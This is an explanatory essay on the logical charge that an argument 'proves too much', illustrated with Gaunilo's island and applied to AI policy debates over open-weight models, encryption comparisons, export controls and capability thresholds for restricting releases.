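# Testing AI safety policy arguments for proving too much

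## What it means for an argument to prove too much

An argument proves too much when its reasoning would also establish another conclusion that people should reject. For example, someone might argue that the government should ban an AI model because it can help criminals. The same reasoning would support banning the telephone, which swindlers have used for more than a century, but hardly anyone thinks governments should have banned it. Someone who wants to ban the model therefore needs a better argument or an explanation of how the model differs from the telephone.

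The speaker never states the rule that connects the fact about criminals to the ban, which is that governments should ban whatever can help criminals. Such a rule is the argument's general premise. The telephone is the comparison case, and the verdict is the judgement most people already hold about it, that telephones should be legal. Someone who charges the argument with proving too much applies the general premise to the comparison case and points out that the result contradicts the verdict.

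Logicians have used the phrase since at least the early nineteenth century. Richard Whately, in *Elements of Rhetoric* (fifth edition, 1836), applied it to an argument that "proves, besides the conclusion drawn, another, which is manifestly inadmissible". His example was Dr Campbell's argument that every correct syllogism assumes what it sets out to prove. Whately answered that this objection, if it held at all, would hold against all reasoning, including Campbell's. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi collects several later definitions in *On Proving Too Much*. One, from J. W. Gilbart's *Logic for the Million* (1857), requires that neither side in the dispute accept the unwanted conclusion. Showing that an argument would also justify banning telephones therefore has no force against an opponent who would gladly ban them.

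### Gaunilo's island

The classic case is an eleventh-century exchange about the existence of God. Anselm's proof runs roughly as follows.

1. God is a being so great that nobody can conceive of a greater.
2. Anyone who hears this description understands it, so the being exists at least in the understanding.
3. It is greater to exist in reality as well as in the understanding than to exist in the understanding alone.
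4. If the being existed in the understanding alone, one could conceive of something greater, namely the same being existing in reality. That contradicts the first step.
5. So the being exists in reality.

Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier, replied to Anselm on behalf of the fool who doubts all this. Gaunilo and Anselm's *In Behalf of the Fool* preserves both sides of the exchange. Gaunilo describes a lost island more excellent than any inhabited country. A listener understands the description, so the island exists in the understanding. If it did not also exist in reality, any real land would be more excellent, and the description would be false. The island must therefore exist. Gaunilo did not know who would be the greater fool, the man who offered him this proof or himself if he accepted it.

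The University of Notre Dame's *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm* summarizes the reply in three steps: if Anselm's proof is sound, there is an equally sound proof of a greatest conceivable island; there is no sound proof of such an island; so Anselm's proof is not sound. The argument is valid. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first premise, which is true only if the two proofs are parallel.

Anselm replied that if anyone could fit his reasoning to anything except the greatest conceivable being, he would find Gaunilo's island and give it to that person, "not to be lost again". He argued that we can conceive of the nonexistence of anything that exists only in some places or at some times. This is true of an island but not, on Anselm's account, of the greatest conceivable being. He was claiming a relevant difference, which is a feature that separates two cases and bears on the point at issue. Exempting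 a favoured case without one is special pleading. Philosophers still disagree about whether Anselm's reply works, but pointing to a relevant difference is the right kind of reply to the charge that an argument proves too much.

### Three diagnoses

If Gaunilo is right that Anselm's proof is flawed, his island example still doesn't show what the flaw is. Mizrahi distinguishes three things a critic might mean by saying that an argument proves too much, and each locates the fault in a different place.

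*A premise is false.* An argument is valid if true premises would guarantee a true conclusion. If the original argument is valid, so is the parallel argument, because it has the same form. But the parallel argument's conclusion is plainly false, so at least one of its premises must be false. Mizrahi infers that the original must also have a false premise.

*The support is inconclusive.* Here the original argument gives reasons that fall short of proof. The parallel argument gives the same sort of reasons for an implausible conclusion, so reasons of that sort do not settle the matter in either case.

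*The form is invalid.* In this case, the premises of both the original and the parallel argument are true, but the parallel conclusion is false. A valid argument with true premises can't have a false conclusion, so the form of the parallel argument is invalid, and the original has the same form.

The last step of the false-premise diagnosis is shakier than Mizrahi makes it look. A false premise in the parallel argument counts against the original only if both arguments share it. The island proof might fail because of something peculiar to islands, and that was Anselm's whole defence. Policy arguments are often easier to handle on this point, as the opening example shows once someone writes it out in full:

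1. This model can help criminals.
2. Governments should ban whatever can help criminals.
3. So governments should ban this model.

The telephone version keeps the second line and replaces the first with the claim that telephones can help criminals, which is true. The false premise must therefore be the second line, which is also in the original argument.

A critic who brings up telephones doesn't need to deny the factual claim about AI, which is true. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, records that people misuse AI systems for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, though it found little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is.

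Invalid form is seldom the right diagnosis for a policy argument. Without its second line, the argument about the model is, strictly speaking, invalid, but only because the speaker left out a step that anyone can supply. Whately noticed that when people say they admit an assertion but deny that it proves anything, they sound as if they are objecting to the reasoning, but very often they are denying an unstated premise. Once that premise is written down, the dispute is about whether it is true.

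Few advocates of a ban would accept that second line anyway. Most make the milder claim that usefulness to criminals counts in favour of a ban. The telephone does not refute this, because its usefulness to swindlers did count against it, though its usefulness to everyone else far outweighed that. Charging the milder premise with proving too much can show only that its support for a ban is inconclusive. The advocate then has to say how much crime the model makes possible, what good it does, and how much of the risk existing tools had already created. Whately allowed for this as well, writing that outside strict science "there may be sound Arguments and valid objections on both sides", and that the real question is which side the weight of evidence favours.

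### Slippery slopes, reductios and badly defended truths

People often mistake the charge of proving too much for a slippery slope argument, which is a prediction. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*, part of a series on a law professors' blog, uses as its classic example the claim that gun registration might lead to gun confiscation. Whether it would depends on what legislators, judges and voters do. An argument that proves too much is faulty regardless of what happens later. If a reason for banning an AI model also applies to encryption software, that reason is already faulty, even if no parliament ever considers banning encryption.

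When a legal argument proves too much, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer calls the fault excess breadth. Mayo reports his example in *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates*. A state forbids the publication of plans for a hydrogen bomb because publication could endanger the public. The same reason would justify banning articles on the dangers of seat belts and motorcycle helmets, which the US First Amendment obviously ought to protect. Someone making a true slippery slope argument, by contrast, accepts that the decision at hand is unobjectionable in itself but warns that it makes some other, bad decision more likely. Mayo adds that there must be intermediate steps between the two decisions.

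He also doubts that the line is always sharp. Courts give reasons, so anyone can examine which other cases those reasons cover. But a grandparent who buys one grandchild an unusually expensive present may worry about setting a precedent without knowing, or needing to know, whether the worry is about what fairness would then require or what the other grandchildren will come to expect. Governments do not always explain themselves as fully as courts do, so some policy disputes are unclear in the same way.

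The distinction still matters because the objection that an argument proves too much needs a different answer from the objection that it starts a slippery slope. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Equality Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* discusses a proposed ban on racial, sexual and religious epithets. If the justification is that epithets are "low-value speech", it may also cover profanity and flag burning. Defenders of the ban can avoid this excess breadth by claiming only that bigoted epithets are of low value. The slippery slope risk remains, since later judges may find that narrower line arbitrary and extend the ban to every epithet. A narrower premise can therefore answer the charge of proving too much, but answering the slippery slope objection takes evidence about how institutions behave.

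A plain *reductio ad absurdum* is more similar to showing that an argument proves too much. Whately distinguished the two by the source of the absurdity. A critic who derives it from the opponent's conclusion has refuted that conclusion, while one who derives it from the opponent's premise has shown that the argument proves too much and has refuted only the premise. For example, a bill to outlaw all software that can help anyone commit a crime would also outlaw web browsers. That objection is a plain reductio because it refutes the bill itself, whatever argument is given for it. The telephone comparison refutes only one argument for banning one model.

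So it would be a mistake to conclude that the model should stay legal. Logicians call this mistake the argument from fallacy, which means inferring that a claim is false because somebody argued for it badly. Whately wrote that an argument that has met a satisfactory answer "ought merely to go for nothing". His example is prisoners who win acquittal by showing that one prosecution witness is an infamous informer, when the rest of the evidence might have convicted them. If a model could walk a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, there might be an excellent case for banning it that had very little to do with the history of the telephone.

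### A five-second check

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander praised the charge for its speed in *Proving Too Much* (2013), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. His first example is the claim that nobody can be an atheist because it is impossible to disprove the existence of God. The same is true of Bigfoot, and most people feel free to disbelieve in Bigfoot. Alexander points out that in a debate with three-minute replies, a speaker can win with any bad argument that takes four minutes to untangle. A comparison case lets the opponent show that the argument is bad without untangling it. He describes meeting an argument about abortion and the Golden Rule that seemed to call for a long inquiry into what it means to will something, and rebutting it in five seconds with a parallel case.

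Whately valued the method for a similar reason. It is hard to explain to someone who has never studied logic why an argument is inconclusive, but that person can see at once that it resembles another argument with an absurd conclusion. Whately also noted that the comparison tends to be funny, so some listeners will take it for a joke and miss the point.

Commenters on Alexander's essay raised further difficulties. One observed that the check shows an argument has a flaw without showing where. Another pointed out that every use of the check relies on an analogy, so the charge begs the question when the analogy itself is in dispute. That objection matters a great deal in AI policy, where the parties commonly agree that encryption should be legal but disagree about whether AI models are anything like it. Another complaint was that the charge can be unfair, because the honest answer is often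 a subtle distinction, which sounds to an audience like an excuse. The check is a good reason to stop trusting an argument as it stands, but in a difficult dispute most of the work still remains.

The name has also caused confusion. Alexander's first sentence says that the "fallacy" of proving too much is when someone challenges an argument in this way, which implies that the critic is at fault. When a reader asked why a valid technique should count as a fallacy, Alexander conceded that the name was confusing and that he had done a poor job of separating the fallacy, which is having an argument that proves too much, from the refutation, which is pointing this out. Another commenter thought that calling such an argument a fallacy also went too far, since proving too much is only a sign that the argument contains a fallacy somewhere.

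### The AI disputes

The AI disputes where people make these comparisons constantly use the terms "weights" and "open-weight model". A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them. Anyone can download, run and modify a model with published weights, called an open-weight model, and the company cannot recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed ones. It credits them with spreading power more widely and making safety research possible, but warns that users can tamper with them after release. Many people call such models "open source", but Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*,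 prefer "open spectrum AI" because openness comes in degrees.

Export controls are laws that require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or, in some cases, to share them with foreigners at home. The United States kept cryptography on its Munitions List, alongside weapons, until 1996 (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

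According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was the first time the department had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and the department's earlier opinions held that using software remotely was not an export. The law firm warned that the department could extend the same reasoning to any company selling AI-driven cloud products. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to report malicious activity to the government (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

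Three arguments for restricting a technology recur in these disputes. The dual-use argument is that the technology can serve harmful as well as good ends. A model that finds security holes for people who patch software can also find them for attackers. The enforcement argument is that the technology makes laws or safeguards harder to enforce. For example, nobody can remotely switch off an open-weight model that a fraudster is running at home. The precautionary argument is that a possible grave harm justifies restriction before anyone has shown that the harm is real. Bengio and colleagues describe the "evidence dilemma" behind this argument, in which early action may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

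Critics test AI safety policy arguments against several main comparison cases. One is general-purpose tools, such as telephones and ordinary computers. These have more uses than anyone could list, and people usually conclude that they should be legal and that the law should punish their misuse. Another is published research, which reaches careful and malicious readers alike. Most people think scientists should be free to publish nearly all of it.

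Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. It protects bank payments and also hides criminals' plans from the police, and most people think even strong encryption should be legal. Some participants in the AI debate already compare open models to encryption. Writing for the Atlantic Council in July 2026, JP Schnapper-Casteras likened proposals to bar Americans from Chinese open models to Washington's campaign against strong encryption in the 1990s, and urged regulators to police "conduct, not code". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues more narrowly that open-weight models resemble encryption more than they resemble centrifuges, because models and encryption both circulate as files that anyone can copy. The ease of copying affects whether a restriction could work, but it doesn't settle whether a restriction that worked would be justified.

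## Stating the argument and choosing a comparison case

A critic has to state the argument precisely before choosing a comparison, because the reason for restricting an open-weight model determines whether a comparison is fair. If the reason is that nobody can recall the copies, encryption software is a fair comparison, because its copies can't be recalled either. It is a poor comparison if the worry is that the model could coach a novice through growing a dangerous virus, because encryption software can't do that.

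### Writing the argument down

The test starts with a quotation from the advocate, because a paraphrase can accidentally change the claim. *Straw man* (Aikin and Casey, 2017) distinguishes three ways of misrepresenting the other side. A critic can distort what opponents said, pick out the weakest thing any of them said (a "weak man"), or attack an argument none of them made (a "hollow man"). Readers can detect the misrepresentation only if they know the correct version, which a quotation gives them.

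Critics can also be too generous. *Don't Feed The Trolls*, a 2014 conference paper, uses "iron man" for an opponent's argument that someone has improperly strengthened, and treats this as a fallacy in its own right. Suppose a senator says that open models should be illegal because terrorists can download them, and a sympathetic journalist reports that the senator is worried about models that can design a pandemic. The journalist has replaced the senator's argument with a different one, even if the new argument may be a good one.

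The next step is to supply the argument's general premise. The senator's is roughly that governments should outlaw anything terrorists can download, which would include bus timetables. A critic should look for the most modest rule that still leads from the senator's fact to the conclusion, because a bolder rule is easier to refute and the senator doesn't need it. But the premise still has to be a general rule. "Governments should outlaw AI models that terrorists can download" excludes bus timetables only by naming AI, so the senator would have to explain what is special about AI.

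The next step is to determine whether the premise is absolute or only one reason among several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) explains that adding a premise to a valid deductive argument never makes it invalid, whereas most everyday reasoning is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn it. A critic can therefore test the senator's premise by asking whether the senator would still ban the model if it would also save a hundred thousand lives by speeding up drug research. If so, the premise is absolute. If the senator hesitates, downloads by terrorists were only one consideration, and the bus timetable shows at most that the support is inconclusive, which is the second of Mizrahi's diagnoses.

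Finally, the argument should name the exact measure it supports, because people use "restrict" to mean anything from a ban to a safety test. Most people would object to a ban on encryption, but few would mind a law that made companies test encryption software before selling it to hospitals. An argument for testing AI models therefore doesn't prove too much just because it also supports testing encryption. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites the failure of export limits on encryption as a reason not to rely on closing access to open models. It also proposes that companies distributing those models commercially should bear legal responsibility for foreseeable harms, and the encryption comparison doesn't count against that measure.

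### The open-weights passage in *Superintelligence Strategy*

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats advanced AI as a national security problem on the scale of nuclear weapons. An appendix discusses what to do about open-weight models. A hurried reader might take its argument to be that governments should ban open-weight models because nobody can recall them, anyone can remove their safeguards, and nobody can see what people do with them.

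All of those reasons are in the text, which lists four risks. People can train a released model further on dangerous material such as virology papers, remove its safeguards, or use it where no company is monitoring them. Later improvements can also make the model more capable than it seemed when its developers tested it. The text adds that a release is irreversible.

The hurried summary proves too much as an argument for a ban. Its general premise is that governments should ban any software that people can modify and use unobserved and that its makers cannot recall. That premise would also require banning encryption software with published source code and every free word processor.

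The authors' conclusion is much narrower. They grant that releasing weights has clear benefits and can even help safety research, and they ask for "rigorous cost-benefit analysis, not an ideological commitment that weights should always be public". They think the risks become acute once a model passes a capability threshold. Their example is a model with the skill of an expert virologist, which could let people with no expertise engineer a catastrophic pathogen. They call it irresponsible to release the weights of models "capable of creating weapons of mass destruction".

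The general premise is roughly that nobody should irrevocably release a thing that would enable non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction. The premise looks absolute above that threshold, because the paper offers no benefit that would excuse a release, but below it the paper weighs costs against benefits. It calls for thorough testing and independent evaluation before the release of models that might have such capabilities, and for an international agreement prohibiting the release of models with the skill of an expert virologist. It also calls for governments to test AI safeguards, partly because much of the relevant weapons knowledge is classified. But it favors liability over licensing, arguing that good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. A developer would be presumed partly responsible if someone used its system to cause significant harm.

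Encryption is not a counterexample to this argument, because it does not help anyone build a weapon of mass destruction. The hurried summary left out that condition, which is the most important part of the argument. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against the same mistake. It distinguishes "open-weight advanced AI" from open-weight models in general, because even the ten most downloaded open models differ too much in capability and risk to share one label.

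The threshold still needs work. The appendix refers to weapons of mass destruction, while the paper's conclusion refers to advanced virology or cyberattack capabilities, a broader category. The paper also reports that some AI systems without safeguards already beat experts on virology benchmarks. A threshold based on benchmark scores might include a model that answers exam questions very well but could not guide a novice through laboratory work.

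Later writers disagree about where the threshold should go and whether it is enough. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would judge an open model by what a well-resourced group could make it do with further training, so an open model would cross the threshold at a lower capability than a closed one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) calls a capability threshold a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule, because two equally capable models can deserve different treatment if, for example, a substitute for one is already available. Bengio and colleagues describe the similar idea of judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. They caution that many small additions can add up to a large one.

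Each of these proposals is a different general premise, so each needs its own comparison cases. The cyberattack version is probably the most exposed to the charge of proving too much, because security firms already use legal software to break into their clients' computers and find the holes. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that power grids and water systems can go years without security updates, so attackers keep an advantage there that they don't have against a frequently updated browser such as Chrome. They would spread dual-use technology widely where it favours defenders, and hold it back where it favours attackers and the harm could be catastrophic. A good comparison case would therefore have to involve technology that favours attackers and could cause catastrophic harm.

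### Choosing the comparison case

A comparison case must satisfy every condition in the general premise. The table below compares several candidates with the premise about weapons of mass destruction.

| Comparison case | Can anyone recall it after release? | Would it let non-experts make a weapon of mass destruction? | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | No | No | Legal |
| Virology papers | No | Probably not on their own | Legal, with rare exceptions |
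| Detailed bioweapon instructions | No | Quite possibly | Keep them secret |
| Samples of dangerous pathogens | Hardly, since holders can grow more | Perhaps, with some skill | Authorized laboratories only |
| Explosives | Often, since police can seize them | No | Authorized buyers only |

Detailed bioweapon instructions fit both conditions best, and Hendrycks and colleagues use the same comparison. The verdict on this case agrees with their premise, which gives the premise some support.

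The argument's defenders should worry about the comparison with virology papers. The first risk they list is that someone might train a model on those papers, so the papers presumably contain a good deal of the dangerous knowledge. Nobody can take back a published paper, so if the papers alone could make a novice dangerous, the premise would imply that much virology research shouldn't be published. Defenders will reply that a model, unlike a paper, can answer questions and spot a beginner's mistakes. The argument depends heavily on that factual claim.

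Explosives meet neither condition very well, yet governments restrict them. This doesn't refute the premise, which gives one sufficient reason for a restriction and allows for others. But explosives are a problem for a critic who defends open models by saying that governments should never restrict things with mostly lawful uses. That critic would also have to accept the open sale of dynamite, which miners and demolition crews use lawfully every day. Dangerous pathogens are another counterexample to that defence. Scientists need them for legitimate research, but they have to justify their access and get authorization, and companies that synthesize DNA screen their customers.

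A critic should check cases where people accept restriction as well as cases where they don't, because almost any restriction seems absurd if we consider only telephones and encryption, and obvious if we consider only uranium and nerve gas. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer to compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies. They set aside electricity, ordinary software and the printing press because these comparisons fail to emphasize AI's national security dangers. That is reasonable if the dangers have already been established on other grounds, but the comparison can't help to establish them, because they were the reason for choosing it.

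The verdict on the comparison case also has to be secure. Ideally, both sides accept it and would have accepted it even if AI models had never been built. "Telephones should be legal" easily meets this standard. "Strong encryption should be legal" is less secure, because software engineers are more likely to accept it than police chiefs are.

### Accepting the unwelcome conclusion

Suppose a police chief argues that governments should ban open models because they put criminals beyond the reach of the law. A critic replies that encryption does that too. Three claims are now in play:

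- **G:** the general premise is true, so governments should ban whatever puts criminals beyond the reach of the law.
- **S:** encryption satisfies that premise.
- **V:** governments should not ban encryption.

G and S together imply that governments should ban encryption. This contradicts V, so at least one of the three is false. The critic expects the chief to give up G. The chief could instead deny S by arguing that investigators have ways around encryption, or give up V and say that governments should ban encryption as well.

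Philosophers have a saying for this, which gives the essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* its title. Modus ponens is reasoning forwards from premises to a conclusion, and modus tollens is reasoning backwards from a false conclusion to a false premise. In one of the essay's examples, if eating dogs is wrong because they are intelligent and can suffer, eating pigs seems wrong too. Some people will stop eating pork, and others will decide there was nothing wrong with eating dogs. Both groups have noticed the same inconsistency, but they can't work out which belief to drop from the inconsistency alone.

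A police chief who would ban encryption has a consistent position, so the critic now has to argue that encryption should be legal instead of assuming it. But cash and curtains also help criminals avoid the police. If they satisfy the premise too, the chief has to accept banning them as well or find a narrower premise.

It makes sense to give up whichever claim one is least sure of. The philosopher G. E. Moore rejected sceptical arguments about the external world because he was more certain that he had hands than that the sceptics' premises were true. *One Man's Modus Ponens* warns that this move can license fanaticism, because someone certain enough of one belief can reject any argument against it. This risk applies to the critic's certainty about encryption as much as to the chief's certainty about crime.

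### Putting numbers on the disagreement

Few people are certain of all three claims, and probability theory limits how confident anyone can consistently be in them. Adams and Levine define the uncertainty of a claim as the probability that it is false. According to a theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits to Patrick Suppes, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Here the premises are G and S, and the conclusion is that V is false. The uncertainty of that conclusion is simply the probability that V is true, so

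P(V) ≤ (1 − P(G)) + (1 − P(S)),

which rearranges to

P(G) + P(S) + P(V) ≤ 2.

Someone who is 0.9 confident that encryption should be legal (V) and 0.6 confident that it satisfies the premise (S) can be at most 0.5 confident in G. Out of a hundred equally likely ways the world might be, V is false in ten and S is false in forty, so both are true in at least fifty. G must be false in all of those.

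That figure is an upper bound, so the right number may be lower. The theorem also doesn't require lowering confidence in G. Someone who started out 0.9 confident in G as well would have a total of 2.4 and would need to reduce it by at least 0.4, which they could do by lowering their confidence in V from 0.9 to 0.5.

The next table gives the highest consistent confidence in G for different levels of confidence in the other two claims.

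| Confidence in V | S at 0.6 | S at 0.8 | S at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

The test weakens quickly when the verdict on the comparison case is contested. Someone who is undecided about encryption and only 0.6 confident that the case fits can still be up to 0.9 confident in the premise. If their confidence in the fit is 0.4, the comparison sets no limit. A closer fit helps, but even at 0.95 an undecided person can still think the premise more likely true than false.

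All of this assumes that the premise is absolute. Suppose the chief meant only that governments should ban whatever puts criminals beyond the reach of the law unless something outweighs that reason. G, S and V can then all be true, because encryption may do enough good to outweigh the trouble it causes. To get a contradiction, the critic needs a fourth claim, that nothing outweighs that reason in the case of encryption. Confidence in the four claims can add up to as much as 3. If confidence in V is 0.9, in S 0.6 and in the fourth claim 0.5, confidence in G can be as high as 3 − 2.0, or 1.0, so the comparison doesn't limit it. A critic who treats this weighing argument as absolute will wrongly limit confidence in G to 0.5. People who value encryption will put the fourth claim well below 0.5, so the test has even less force for them.

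Piling up similar cases can mislead in the same way. Suppose a critic of the absolute premise cites encrypted messages, hard drives, phone calls and email, with confidence of 0.9 in V and 0.6 in S each time. Each case alone caps G at 0.5. If the four were independent, the cap would fall to 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. But anyone who is wrong about encrypted email is probably wrong about encrypted messages for the same reason. If the critic is either right about all four cases or wrong about all four, the cap stays at 0.5. Cash would be a better second case than another form of encryption, because the critic could be wrong about encryption and still be right about cash.

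## Telling a relevant difference from special pleading

When a critic shows that an argument for banning open models would also justify banning encryption, the advocate usually replies that AI is different. AI does differ from encryption in many ways, but most of them have no bearing on whether either should be banned. For example, AI models can write poetry, unlike encryption software, but that isn't a reason to ban them and allow encryption.

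### What makes a difference relevant

The philosophers Trudy Govier and André Juthe have studied how people refute an argument by setting a parallel one beside it. Govier (1985) writes in *Logical Analogies* that the critic keeps the core of the argument and varies whatever is incidental. In one of her examples, Norman Podhoretz argued that marijuana leads to heroin in a substantial number of cases, because nearly all heroin addicts had started with marijuana. A philosopher named Heidelberger replied that nearly all of them had started with water.

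Podhoretz's argument relied only on what addicts had consumed earlier, which includes water, so replying that marijuana is a drug and water isn't would not have defended it. A better reply would be that nearly everyone drinks water, whereas marijuana smokers take up heroin far more often than other people do. If true, this difference would be relevant because it bears on whether one habit leads to the other.

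Juthe (2008), in *Refutation by Parallel Argument*, gives a more exact account. The verdict on the comparison case depends on certain features. The two cases are parallel if each of those features has a counterpart in the disputed case, and any missing counterpart is a relevant difference. He applies this to Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion. In her example, you wake up to find that music lovers have kidnapped you and connected a violinist to your kidneys, and he will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Most people think you may disconnect him, so Thomson infers that a right to life doesn't always outweigh a right over one's own body.

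Juthe lists several possible differences. Disconnecting the violinist lets him die, whereas abortion kills. The violinist is a stranger, whereas parents have duties to their children. Pregnancy restricts a woman's life much less than lying plugged into a violinist would. Each of these might help explain why disconnecting him seems permissible, but his fame isn't a relevant difference because it doesn't help explain this.

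Critics also have to be careful about which rule they attribute to the advocate. Govier (1989), in *Analogies and Missing Premises*, points out that no two cases are exactly alike and people often notice an important resemblance before they can describe it. She discusses a letter to a newspaper that compared breathing other people's smoke to eating half-chewed food off a stranger's plate. The implied rule might be that nobody should have to take in what someone else's body has already used. That would rule out sharing a lift, since the passengers breathe each other's air, but the writer probably had a narrower rule in mind. Govier therefore prefers to argue about the cases themselves. This is good advice for interpreting a letter, but a law is a general rule, so people who want a law eventually have to state their rule.

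Juthe's tactical reason for asking for the rule is that people can answer any comparison with "that's not the same thing". A Swedish newspaper once asked why most of us lock the lavatory door, to challenge the view that only people with something to hide should object to surveillance. A supporter of surveillance could reply that using the lavatory is nothing like using the internet. Juthe suggests treating the locked door as a counterexample to the rule that people with nothing to hide shouldn't mind being watched. The supporter then has to propose a better rule that specifies which differences matter.

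### Treating like cases alike

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare held that moral judgements are universalizable, meaning that people contradict themselves if they judge two situations differently while admitting that the situations share all their universal descriptive properties. A universal property can be described without naming a particular person or thing, so "nobody can recall it" describes one but "Anthropic made it" doesn't. A police chief who says that open models should be illegal because criminals can hide behind them therefore has to say the same about anything else criminals can hide behind, or point to a further difference.

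Juthe relies on a similar principle, that the same judgement applies to any two things that are relevantly similar and have no relevant difference. He calls breaking it inconsequence, which is not quite self-contradiction, but he thinks rational discussion is impossible without the principle. He imagines someone who keeps using an argument while admitting that it is just like one he has already rejected as circular.

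A rule can easily meet Hare's requirement formally, by avoiding proper names, and still single out one target. For example, the police chief could propose a ban on "software that criminals can download and that predicts the next word of a text", which describes language models without naming them.

### Five checks

Five checks help to separate relevant differences from special pleading.

1. *The advocate can state the difference as a rule that names no favoured case.* Suppose a company that sells access to closed models wants a ban on open ones because fraudsters use them. Fraudsters use closed models too. If the company replies only that its own products are in a different category, it fails the check. It passes if it says that governments should ban models that fraudsters can use and whose makers have no way to cut them off. That rule spares its competitors' closed models as well as its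 own.

2. *The difference bears on how the harm arises.* If the worry is that a novice might grow a dangerous virus, a model's ability to spot a beginner's mistakes passes, because those mistakes might otherwise have stopped the novice. The amount of electricity the model uses fails, although it would pass in an argument about carbon emissions.

3. *There is a reason for the difference apart from rescuing the argument.* The fact that nobody can recall an open model passes. People already treat irreversibility as a reason for caution in other areas, such as releasing a foreign beetle to eat a crop pest. But suppose the police chief says that governments should ban whatever helps criminals hide, unless it works by scrambling messages. This names no product and has something to do with how criminals hide, but the chief's only reason for the exemption is that the rule would otherwise cover encryption.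 It doesn't matter much when the advocate thought of the difference, since people often notice a good reason only after someone has given them a counterexample.

4. *Evidence shows that the difference holds now.* The claim that companies can withdraw closed models passes, because Anthropic switched off Mythos and Fable for every user in June 2026. The claim that a certain model could guide a novice through laboratory work fails if the only evidence is a high score on a virology exam. It might pass after a trial with real novices, or with next year's model, so this check needs repeating. An advocate who is worried about next year's model can say so, but that is a precautionary argument and needs a different defence.

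5. *The advocate accepts the rule's results elsewhere, including unwelcome ones.* A biologist who would keep back any publication that lets non-experts make a weapon of mass destruction passes if she would also keep back her own best paper. A company fails if it opposes its rivals' open releases because nobody can recall them and then publishes an equally capable model itself.

Failing the last check counts against the advocate more than against the rule. In one of Juthe's examples, someone argues that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol. An opponent replies that driving without a seat belt should be legal by the same reasoning, because it is no more dangerous than hang gliding. This reply works only against someone who supports seat-belt laws. Similarly, the company's hypocrisy doesn't show that publishing the model was safe, and a more consistent advocate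 could still defend the rule.

### Monster-barring and honest repair

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied how mathematicians respond to counterexamples. The main example in Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, is Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then

V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a small cube attached to the middle of a larger cube's top face makes a solid with 16 corners, 24 edges and 11 faces, and 16 − 24 + 11 = 3.

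One response to a counterexample is to redefine a term to exclude it, which Lakatos called monster-barring. For example, a mathematician might declare that a cube with another cube on top was never really a polyhedron. In *Grappling with Monsters*, Campbell calls monster-barring the most common defence.

It is more honest to find where the proof goes wrong. A well-known proof cuts the faces into triangles by drawing lines between corners. Each line normally adds one edge and splits a face in two, so V − E + F stays the same. On the double cube, however, the exposed part of the large cube's top is a ring around the small cube. A line from an inner corner of the ring to an outer one adds an edge without splitting the face, so the total falls by one. The repair is to add the condition that no face is a ring. Lakatos calls this lemma-incorporation, because the mathematician writes a hidden assumption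 of the proof (a lemma) into the theorem.

Suppose an advocate says governments should restrict every dual-use technology, and a critic brings up encryption. The advocate might reply that encryption isn't really dual-use because its true purpose is to protect people. This is monster-barring, and someone could just as easily say the same about a model that finds security holes so that people can patch them. The honest repair is to add a missing condition, such as requiring that the technology would let non-experts kill thousands of people.

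The honest repair also creates more work. Lakatos's rules, which *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) quotes, require the improved conjecture to replace the old one, and mathematicians then have to recheck what they had concluded from the old one. If the advocate had also used the old premise to argue for restricting models that write convincing scam emails, the advocate now needs a new argument for that policy. An advocate who applies the new condition to encryption but not to scam emails hasn't repaired the premise.

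### Isolated demands for rigor

Special pleading can also apply to standards of proof. Scott Alexander calls this an "isolated demand for rigor", a strict standard that someone applies only to the other side. Slate Star Codex's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014) begins with a passage by the philosopher John Perry about Heraclitus, who supposedly thought that nobody could step in the same river twice. Perry imagines someone claiming Heraclitus's ox by arguing that it has changed since Heraclitus bought it, so it is a different ox. Perry expects that Heraclitus would quickly have found a more practical theory of identity. Alexander objects to a Heraclitus who applies the strict theory only when he wants other people's cows, but not to one who applies it to everyone and gives up owning things.

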